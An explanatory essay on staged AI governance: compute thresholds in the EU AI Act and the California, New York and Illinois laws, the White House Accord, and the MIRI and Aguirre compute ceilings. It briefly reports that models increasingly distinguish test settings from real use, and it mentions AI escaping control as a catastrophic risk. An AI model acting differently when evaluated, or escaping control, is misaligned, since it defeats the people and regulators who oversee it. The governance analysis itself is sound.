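# Staged AI governance with a capped tier under oversight and a growing unregulated tier

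## The capped tier, the unregulated tier and the question between them

Many schemes for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) place some systems under limits and oversight and leave the rest free to grow. The line between them is usually drawn by a government or an AI company. No single proposal is called staged governance with a capped tier, but the pattern appears in laws in force, draft treaties, AI companies' safety policies, a policy scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A* and economists' models of gradual release. All of them assume that the unregulated systems can keep growing for years without making the line pointless, and it is far from obvious that they can.

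### Models, training and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially an enormous list of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Developers find these numbers by training the network. In the main stage, pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through it and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A cheaper second stage, post-training, adapts the model to particular uses, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems.

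Inference is the running of a finished model, such as when a chatbot computes a reply to someone planning a trip. Deployment is putting the model to real use, either for the public or only for the developer's own staff, and usually inside a larger product with an interface and filters. Many copies of one model can run at once. A single training run takes far more computation than a single request, but requests are so numerous that most AI computation already went to inference, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

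Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and its inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, compares such a total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where raising the exponent by one means ten times as much compute. The biggest training runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

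A FLOP of training compute also produces more capability than it used to. Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a given capability needs, improves as methods and data improve. The law-journal article cites research on language models in which better algorithms were equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base date. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP carried out thirty months after the base date has an effective compute of about 10^26 FLOP.

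The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given time, so a model can drop out of it without changing. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whereas users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Developers cannot recall open weights after release, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model without monitoring.

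### Caps, triggers and ceilings

A cap here is a fixed limit that separates systems under special rules from the rest. Caps take two forms, which are easy to confuse because both appear as a number in a legal text. A trigger is a cap that developers may cross, but crossing it brings duties such as testing or reporting. The European Union's AI Act has a trigger at 10^25 FLOP, and a United States executive order, since revoked, had one at 10^26. A ceiling is a cap that nobody may cross, so training a model above it is itself a violation. One draft treaty against superintelligence sets a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP. Some proposals combine the two, with duties that grow heavier up to a ceiling and exceptions above it for bodies such as an international research consortium.

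The capped tier is whatever the cap subjects to limits and oversight, whether models, firms or data centres. The unregulated tier is everything the cap's rules don't cover. The term "unregulated" is convenient but slightly misleading, since ordinary law still applies there. Regardless of any compute threshold, a company that sells a small model under false claims can be sued for false advertising, and a person harmed by the model can try to prove negligence.

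What should the number count? Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, sort the options into properties of the developer, of the cost, of the model and of its impact. They advise against generic measures of the developer such as headcount. Some of the leading AI companies have few employees by ordinary business standards, and a staff threshold would bring in huge firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. With the developer's size set aside, a cap can limit three things:

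- Training compute. The EU's 10^25 FLOP trigger is of this kind.
- Capability. A rule might apply to any model that scores above a set level on tests of finding software vulnerabilities, because such a model could help with cyberattacks.
- Amount in use. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, the participating countries hold their production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold growth a year. The passage quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* gives the United States a limit of 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032 (an H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip).

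The limit on amount rises every year, which is odd for a cap. It still sets a maximum at any moment, and in the scenario, firms pay for permits to stay under it.

### Growth in capability and growth in amount

The unregulated tier can grow in two ways. Its systems can become more capable, so that next year's small model can do what only a frontier model can do now. Or people can run more of the same systems, in more places and for more purposes.

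Limiting training compute does not limit how many copies of a model run after training, and limiting only the number of chips in use still lets developers run a better model on each chip. The number of copies matters in its own right because, as Sastry and colleagues observe, a model's impact increases with how widely people deploy it. The law-journal article's examples include cyberattacks that run many instances in parallel and disinformation campaigns that reach more people with more personal messages, neither of which requires a more capable model than the attacker already has.

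The distinction between training and inference compute is useful but imperfect. Developers have found that a model often does better on hard problems if it spends more computation on intermediate steps before answering, a technique known as inference-time scaling. Users can apply a cruder version without the developer's help by asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best reply. Both methods use more inference compute to produce what looks from the outside like higher capability. A regulator who holds training compute fixed and lets inference compute grow therefore also allows some capability growth, and how much is hard to predict.

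### Why people want it, and why others do not

The most obvious attraction is that people get the benefits of AI now. Anthony Aguirre wants very strict limits on some AI and wide freedom for the rest. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, to prevent systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He wants what he calls Tool AI to flourish below the caps in medicine, science and education. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has a similar view. "We're not exactly de-growthers," he told Semafor, adding that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth.

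The burden also falls on few firms. Training a frontier model is so expensive (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million) that a high compute threshold covers only firms that can afford lawyers and safety staff, and exempts universities and small companies. Regulators in other fields often set stricter rules for the largest firms. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for example, face closer supervision than small ones.

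Aguirre writes that overwhelming majorities of the public want useful tools and slower, more careful development, but do not want smarter-than-human AI. Those preferences are close to a two-tier scheme. Opinion was more divided in a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, in which 48% called themselves worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% optimistic or excited. A divided public may still be easier to win over to a partial limit than to a total one. *A short summary of AI 2040* argues that a complete and permanent pause will almost certainly collapse within years or decades and cannot stop every covert project while it lasts.

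Opponents of the capped tier include some accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right, the capped tier imposes a burden without any benefit. Others object to a cap's effects on the market. Sastry and colleagues report that critics of licences for large-scale computing expect barriers to competition, more centralised power, and regulators who end up serving the firms they license. These are serious drawbacks, and they remain even when a rule applies to only a handful of firms, because it also gives those firms a privileged relationship with the state.

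Other skeptics accept that the danger is real but think the line between the tiers will not hold. Their objections matter most for the arrangement itself, because they apply even if everyone agrees on the aim.

### Four premises

The case for capping one tier and freeing the other needs all of the following to be true.

1. The serious danger lies inside the capped tier.
2. Developers and regulators can tell in time which side of the line a system is on.
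3. What lies outside the cap stays below the danger as it grows.
4. Governments can move the line before it fails.

Scale is a reasonable guide to danger for general-purpose models, but not for at least some specialised models in chemistry and biology. General-purpose models improve fairly smoothly with training compute, though particular abilities sometimes appear with little warning. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. If dangerous abilities arrive in the same way, it makes sense to look for them in the largest models. But when users set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to look for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. These included known chemical warfare agents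 and new compounds with predicted toxicity as high or higher. No compute threshold anywhere near the frontier would have covered MegaSyn.

Measuring a model in time is hard because the earliest available measure, training compute, is the one least closely tied to danger. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test the model only once it exists and count its users only after release. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer cannot be expected to have followed special rules on training data if it learns only after deployment that the rules applied. They conclude that regulators should not use training compute alone, and that it works best as a first filter. Capability is more closely tied to danger, but the tests for it are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results before deployment do not reliably predict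 usefulness or risk in the real world, and notes that models distinguish test settings from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A model that behaves differently under test could end up on the wrong side of a capability line even if nobody cheated.

Whether the unregulated tier stays safe depends on how quickly it follows the frontier. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, and CFG's *Beyond the binary* puts the lag at only a few months. If these estimates are about right, any worrying capability at the frontier will be available to download roughly a year later, unless something stops it. A large open-weight model may formally exceed the cap, but that helps only before release, because regulators can't enforce requirements on the copies afterwards. Smaller models also improve through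 distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

The remaining option is to move the line between the tiers. Governments may want to raise a cap when developers can offer a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They may want to lower it when small models turn out to be dangerous. Both moves face what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work and waiting for proof may mean acting after the harm. Lowering a cap is harder than raising it, because open weights are already out and developers have spent money on systems they want to use. A long-standing cap also lets an overhang build up, a stock of compute or methods that developers are barred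 from using but could turn to at once if the rules failed.

Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. He grants that if the most capable systems followed the same trend, a compute limit would not stay useful for very long. The study's rate almost exactly matches the nine-month doubling for language models. Over five years it comes to a factor of about 100, so a line that starts at 10^25 FLOP would have to come down to about 10^23 to keep covering the same capability. The law-journal article counted more than 200 models above 10^23 FLOP when it appeared. On these numbers, if a government kept lowering its line to match, the rule would lose much of the narrowness that made it attractive.

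## What present law covers and what it leaves out

Four laws now single out general-purpose AI models by the compute used to train them: the EU AI Act and statutes in California, New York and Illinois. Under each law, training a model with more than a set amount of compute triggers duties, mostly to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. None of the laws caps compute, so a developer that accepts these duties may train a model of any size.

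### The European line

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model gets that status if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high impact capabilities once cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission bases its own decisions on criteria that include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*.

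The threshold is therefore not rigid in either direction. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also apply the systemic-risk rules to a model below the threshold. It has reason to want this power, since it acknowledges in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that some smaller models may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a long task). None of the American statutes lets an official bring an individual model below the threshold under the rules in this way.

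Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, so the EU's lower tier is lightly regulated rather than unregulated. A developer can't leave this tier simply by shrinking a model, because the European Commission's guidelines treat smaller variants as general-purpose models if the larger originals qualified. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also lists model evaluations and cybersecurity. Notice is due within two weeks of meeting the test for systemic risk or of learning that a model will meet it, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, so it may be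 due before training has finished.

### Three states with one definition

The American laws define their central terms in almost the same words. The first of them, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The operation count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and a *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

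In California, every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model that includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they test for and address catastrophic risk. Every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a frontier model could materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, by helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without human oversight or escaping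 control.

New York's law applies from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the statement mostly names owners and contacts, and the text lists no grounds for refusing one. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest firm the rule covers. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Legislators cut these maximums from $10 million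 and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Illinois has gone furthest. SB 315, signed by Governor J.B. Pritzker on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which California and New York do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill, printed before the signing as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars any financial interest between auditor and developer beyond the fee. The auditor reports on the developer's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the law, including with its own framework, but does not assess whether the model is safe enough to release. The disclosure and whistleblower rules take effect in January 2027 and the framework and audit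 requirements in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three states have in effect created a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all of them.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred to ask AI companies for cooperation rather than require it. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access* reports that President Trump signed an order directing agencies to request early access to companies' models. On 29 September 2026, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers of safeguards: internal controls during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls,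 an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, and executives from companies such as Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On paper, the promise of an outside auditor goes beyond what California or New York demands, so Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was a little unfair to sum up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." But the reported terms contain no compute figure or capability level, so a company's tier depends only on whether it signed.

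| Rule | Quantity and number | Main duties | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or designation by the Commission | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Models below the line that the Commission has not designated; general-purpose ones keep the lighter duties |
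| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10^26 FLOP; revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Report on each new model, report incidents in 15 days; large developers also follow a published safety framework | Foundation models at or below 10^26 FLOP; specialised models of any size |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Similar to California, but incidents in 72 hours; large developers file a statement every two years | Same as California, plus academic research at the state's accredited universities |
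| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 and partly 2028 | Same as California | Similar to California, but incidents in 72 hours; large developers file a yearly statement and hire a yearly auditor | Same as California |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | None | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor and a board committee, all voluntary | Every company that did not sign |

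### Gaps in the state laws

Some gaps in the state laws follow directly from the 10^26 threshold, while others come from the laws' definitions.

The state laws define a frontier model as a type of foundation model, so they would not cover a specialised tool like MegaSyn, however much compute was used to train it. They also seem to leave out most companies that adapt someone else's model. California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute to train the model. A company that downloads a very large open-weight model and retrains it for a small fraction of the original cost has not done that. New York's first version appears to have covered cheaper models derived from frontier ones if the compute cost more than $5 million, judging from Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the amended text has no such clause.

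The revenue test can keep a well-funded start-up from counting as a large frontier developer. Suppose a start-up raises $2 billion, spends $500 million of it on compute in its first year and sells nothing. New York's original law would have treated it as a large developer, because the threshold was $100 million of total spending on compute for training frontier models. Under the revenue test, it owes only the basic report and incident notices, however capable its model is. Even those duties are weakly backed, since the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois name only large frontier developers.

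The California and Illinois laws also yield little information about models below the line. They encourage frontier developers to report incidents with their smaller models but don't require it, and they impose no reporting duty on companies that train only smaller models. Such reports would be one of the better ways to learn that the line is in the wrong place. California's legislative findings acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

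### Why legislators chose compute

Compute is attractive mainly because a developer can calculate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they run, all of which it has to know anyway. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a developer would need about a thousand such chips for a year to reach the European threshold and about ten thousand to reach the American one. Real training runs fall short of the rated speed, so they need more chips. The developer can calculate the total before training begins, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model.

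Compute is also hard to manipulate, since a developer that cuts it will usually end up with a weaker model. Because it tracks cost, it keeps universities and small companies out of scope. California's SB 53 directs the officials who review its definitions to aim for similar qualities in future definitions, which should be simple, easy for developers to apply early, and verifiable by outsiders.

Heim and Koessler treat compute as an "initial filter" rather than a measure of risk. Compute should determine which models get a closer look, and evaluations of those models should determine what precautions the developer must take. The filter is meant to give regulators visibility into models that might do large-scale harm and to make companies spend money on understanding them. Regulators could also require precautions for any model above the compute threshold, provided developers can drop those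 that turn out to be unnecessary.

American state law uses the filter but leaves the second stage to the companies. A large developer sets its own capability thresholds, runs its own assessments and chooses its own mitigations. The attorney general in New York or Illinois can seek a fine if a developer breaks its framework, but neither state's statute sets a minimum safety standard for the framework. This may be sensible while nobody knows what the standard should be, but it falls short of the independent scrutiny that makes the filter argument persuasive. The Illinois auditors will close part of that gap.

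### Is compute still a useful filter?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected in 2024 that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and shifting, and that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the role they give to compute, which is to filter models for closer review. They argue that the filter can be crude because the review corrects its mistakes. They accept that better algorithms weaken the link between compute and risk over time, but expect the change to be gradual.

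The filter argument answers the complaint that compute thresholds catch too much, but leaves Hooker's worry about what they miss mostly unanswered. The developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold writes some reports, and in Europe it can argue that the model should be exempt. But if a dangerous model stays below the threshold, nobody takes the closer look that was supposed to correct the mistake. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks and say that other regulation would deal with part of the problem. Only the European law has a direct remedy, the power to designate individual models, and using it depends on someone noticing the model.

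It is also difficult to decide which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the compute of pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so including it would barely change the total. But they also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Together, these figures support Hooker's position more than they support the filter. A developer could pre-train a model at 6×10^24 FLOP, add a little fine-tuning and stay well under the European threshold, yet the model might perform like one trained at several times that threshold. The European recitals and all three state laws do count post-training compute. That is the safer choice if developers come to use much more of it, but it cannot account for improvements that use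 almost no compute.

### Regulating the developer instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes placing duties on large AI developers as companies instead of sorting models, with a trigger such as total yearly spending on AI research and development or on compute. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way because their products change too fast for rules about each one. The paper estimates that five to ten companies make frontier systems in the United States.

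Critics of rules triggered by a model's training compute make two main complaints. The first is that powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware, and their abilities increasingly depend on those additions and on the compute used to run them. The training compute of any one model is therefore a weaker measure of what a system can do than it used to be. The second is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated. Critics of SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, pointed out that as compute became cheaper, the bill would eventually cover many models beyond those at the frontier. Its drafters responded by adding a second condition, that the model must have cost at least $100 million to train.

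A rule about large developers can also deal directly with dangers that belong to a company rather than to a model, such as a leak of secret training methods or an employee who sabotages the systems that keep internal AI safe. It would cover a rich company that trains only models just below 10^26 FLOP and gets more out of them with clever software and heavy use. The state laws miss that company, whatever its revenue, because the revenue test applies only to developers that meet the compute test.

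The proposal looks weaker on the cases that worry skeptics of the two-tier arrangement most:

- A small company with a dangerous model. If the company trained the model cheaply by distillation, its yearly spending could be far below any sensible trigger. A low compute threshold might catch it; a spending test for large developers would not.
- Open weights after release. The original developer may be large and well supervised, but the people who modify and run the downloaded copies are not.
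- Specialised models. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow machine learning out of their proposal, so another MegaSyn would be as free as it is now.

Foreign developers are a problem for any of these rules, but especially for a spending test, because a California regulator cannot easily inspect the accounts of a foreign company that has only put its model weights online.

Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that they are trying to regulate the places where new and poorly understood dangers will appear first, and those probably are the largest developers. I find that fair as far as it goes.*

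 It is an argument for watching the capped tier well, though, and gives little reason to relax about the tier outside it.

### How a fixed trigger drifts

Over time, more new models cross a fixed compute threshold, and the models below it get better.

The first drift is easy to estimate from the growth of training runs. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year since 2010, so a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the same total about 20 months later. If growth continued at that rate from the 10^26 FLOP of 2025, the largest runs of 2028 would use about 6.4×10^27 FLOP. A developer could then cross the American threshold with 1/64 of the leader's compute and the European threshold with 1/640. By then, rules written for a handful of companies would apply to many ordinary ones, though growth could well slow as training runs become more expensive. From 2027,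 New York and Illinois must publish lists of the large developers that have filed statements, which will provide an official count of the biggest companies but not of models.

The second drift comes from efficiency. If efficiency doubles every nine months, the rate cited earlier, a model trained just under the compute threshold in 2028 would match one trained with about 16 times as much compute in 2025. A developer's compute records would not show the change.

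Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, while a growing number of poorly resourced developers above it, or evidence that the models there are fairly harmless, would be a reason to raise it. Legislators have dealt mainly with the burden on small companies. The $500 million revenue test exempts these companies from the heaviest duties even if their models cross 10^26 operations, and the $100 million condition in SB 1047 had a similar purpose. The state laws have no comparable provision to cover a small model that has become dangerous.

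Read literally, the instructions for future revisions would also raise the thresholds as the frontier advances. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art", and California's reviewers are to keep the definition of a frontier model at the frontier. But a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2030, when it may be far behind the best models and well below a revised threshold. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number. That seems right here, because a threshold that follows the frontier will move further each year from one that marks a fixed level of danger.

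## Proposed ceilings on training compute

Several proposals go further than current laws and would ban anyone, including governments, from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. Smaller systems would stay mostly unregulated. The proposals are usually draft international treaties, because a developer banned in one country can move its work to another.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The draft provides the full text of an agreement in fifteen articles, with the United States and China as the first members of the governing council. The agreement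 is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until development can safely resume, potentially for decades.

### What the MIRI agreement allows

The agreement sorts new training runs by their total compute:

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without approval or oversight.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. The treaty's technical body can then ask for copies of the model as training proceeds, and can order a pause if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying.
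- Above 10^24 FLOP, governments must prohibit the run.

The technical body may grant exceptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

People could keep using any model trained before the agreement took effect, whatever its size. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many have open weights, so nobody could stop people from running them. Governments could still prevent large modifications, so the agreement prohibits post-training an old model with more than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run at around a million dollars, which would limit post-training to roughly $100,000 of computation. That is probably enough for a hospital to adapt a model to its own records, but tight for a company that wants to make an old model much more capable.

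The exemption for old models gives a company that expects the treaty a good reason to finish its largest training run before the deadline. The exemption also depends on Scher and colleagues' judgment in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They say that governments would have to control inference as well as training once a model could substantially automate AI research. Each year the treaty is delayed therefore makes it more likely that the exemption will cover a model that should not be exempt.

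### What sixteen chips can do

To keep developers from secretly exceeding the ceiling on training, the agreement requires owners to keep any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Owners of larger clusters keep their property and can still use it for permitted work, such as running old models.

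The limit of 16 comes from a calculation about time. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in a 16-bit number format and about 2×10^15 in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which they consider realistic but optimistic:

- 16 chips × 2×10^15 operations a second × 0.5 = 1.6×10^16 operations a second
- 10^24 ÷ 1.6×10^16 = 6.25×10^7 seconds, or a little over 720 days

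At the chip's exact speed, which is slightly lower, someone who wanted to break the ceiling on an unmonitored cluster would have to run it for 730 days (two years), and might well be caught.

The same cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The chip limit therefore protects the ceiling much better than it protects the lower thresholds. In those 73 days, the owner of a legal cluster could secretly complete a run that needed approval, or post-train an old model up to the prohibited amount. Scher and colleagues accept that people could reach 10^22 FLOP on undeclared chips, and think that training on this scale probably poses little risk.

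Ten 16-chip clusters working together would reach 10^24 FLOP in 73 days, with about $5 million of hardware. MIRI's proposed agreement would forbid owners to link them and restrict research into training methods that work across scattered sites. But inspectors would have to find the clusters to enforce the ban on linking them, and MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 chips "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

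### Why the line is at 10^24

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that "nobody knows" how much compute a dangerous system needs. Developers have scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and a model's error in predicting text, but they can't tell from a given error what the model will be able to do in the world. The relationships also hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

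MIRI would rather limit capability, but it proposes limiting compute because developers can estimate compute before a dangerous model exists. It calls its use of these thresholds a gamble. It is betting that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build superintelligence with the methods and data that exist when the agreement begins, and that secret research will not make 10^22 FLOP enough.

The bet on existing methods looks fairly good, because the largest runs of 2025 probably used a hundred times as much compute as the ceiling allows, and MIRI itself did not think the resulting models were dangerous in the relevant sense. The bet on secret research is much harder to assess, because the evidence would be hidden in other people's laboratories.

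MIRI chose a low number for several reasons. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. MIRI also expected the agreement to take one or two years to come into force, and models trained with 10^24 FLOP would improve in the meantime.

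There are also reasons to set the ceiling higher. A low ceiling gives up valuable uses of AI, and a run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one on 1,000. MIRI chose 10^22 FLOP as the lower limit partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless.

I think these arguments support a ceiling somewhere below the frontier, but not 10^24 specifically. Someone who accepted all of them could just as easily choose a number three times higher or lower. MIRI says it is not tied to the exact figures, and the treaty lets its technical body change them unless either the United States or China vetoes the change.

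### Restricting research as well

Under a ceiling on compute, developers could still make each operation more productive. The agreement would therefore restrict research into better ways of training general-purpose models and into faster or more efficient AI chips. Officials would sort the restricted topics into "controlled" research, which governments would monitor, and "banned" research, which nobody could do. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

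For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the training code, they would have evidence of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. They defend it by arguing that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, so ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. A different approach to AI might also need far less compute than current methods, and they concede that the agreement would fail if such an approach succeeded.

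Scher and colleagues do not expect their ceiling to hold if capability keeps growing freely underneath it, so they propose research restrictions to try to stop that growth too. People could still expand their use of old models and develop specialised ones, but the governing council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. Anyone who favours ceilings because they leave most AI development alone will find much less of that freedom here than the training thresholds suggest.

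### Aguirre's higher cap and graded tiers

*How to not build AGI*, from Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, sets its ceiling a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. This hard limit covers the total compute that goes into any AI output, including the model's training. A separate limit caps the rate at which a system runs at 10^20 FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second. By Aguirre's rough conversion, the reporting rate equals about 1,000 H100 chips doing inference, so the rate limit equals about 100,000.

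The limit on computing rate stops a developer from training a model just below the training ceiling and then connecting a huge number of fast copies into one system. The MIRI agreement has no equivalent limit, though it lets officials slow chips down when they cannot otherwise tell training from inference.

When Aguirre wrote, 10^27 FLOP was more than any developer had used to train a model, so his cap would have taken nothing away on its first day. At the growth rate cited earlier, the largest runs would reach his cap about 20 months after passing 10^26 FLOP. He means it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and accepts that a limit this high is unlikely to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) powerful enough to disrupt society. Below the cap, he relies on legal liability and on tiers that depend on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is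 strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. The table of tiers in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* works as follows:

- A system weak in all three properties has no special requirements.
- A system strong in one property needs no permission for training, but may need an approved safety case before deployment, depending on its risk and use. GPT-4 belongs here, since Aguirre classes it as general but not as strongly autonomous or intelligent.
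- For a system strong in two, the developer registers the training with a national authority. Before deployment, it needs an approved safety case and independent audits.
- For a system strong in all three, the authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. Deployment requires guarantees about control and security, including an off switch that nobody can remove.
- Any model over either compute cap is prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap.

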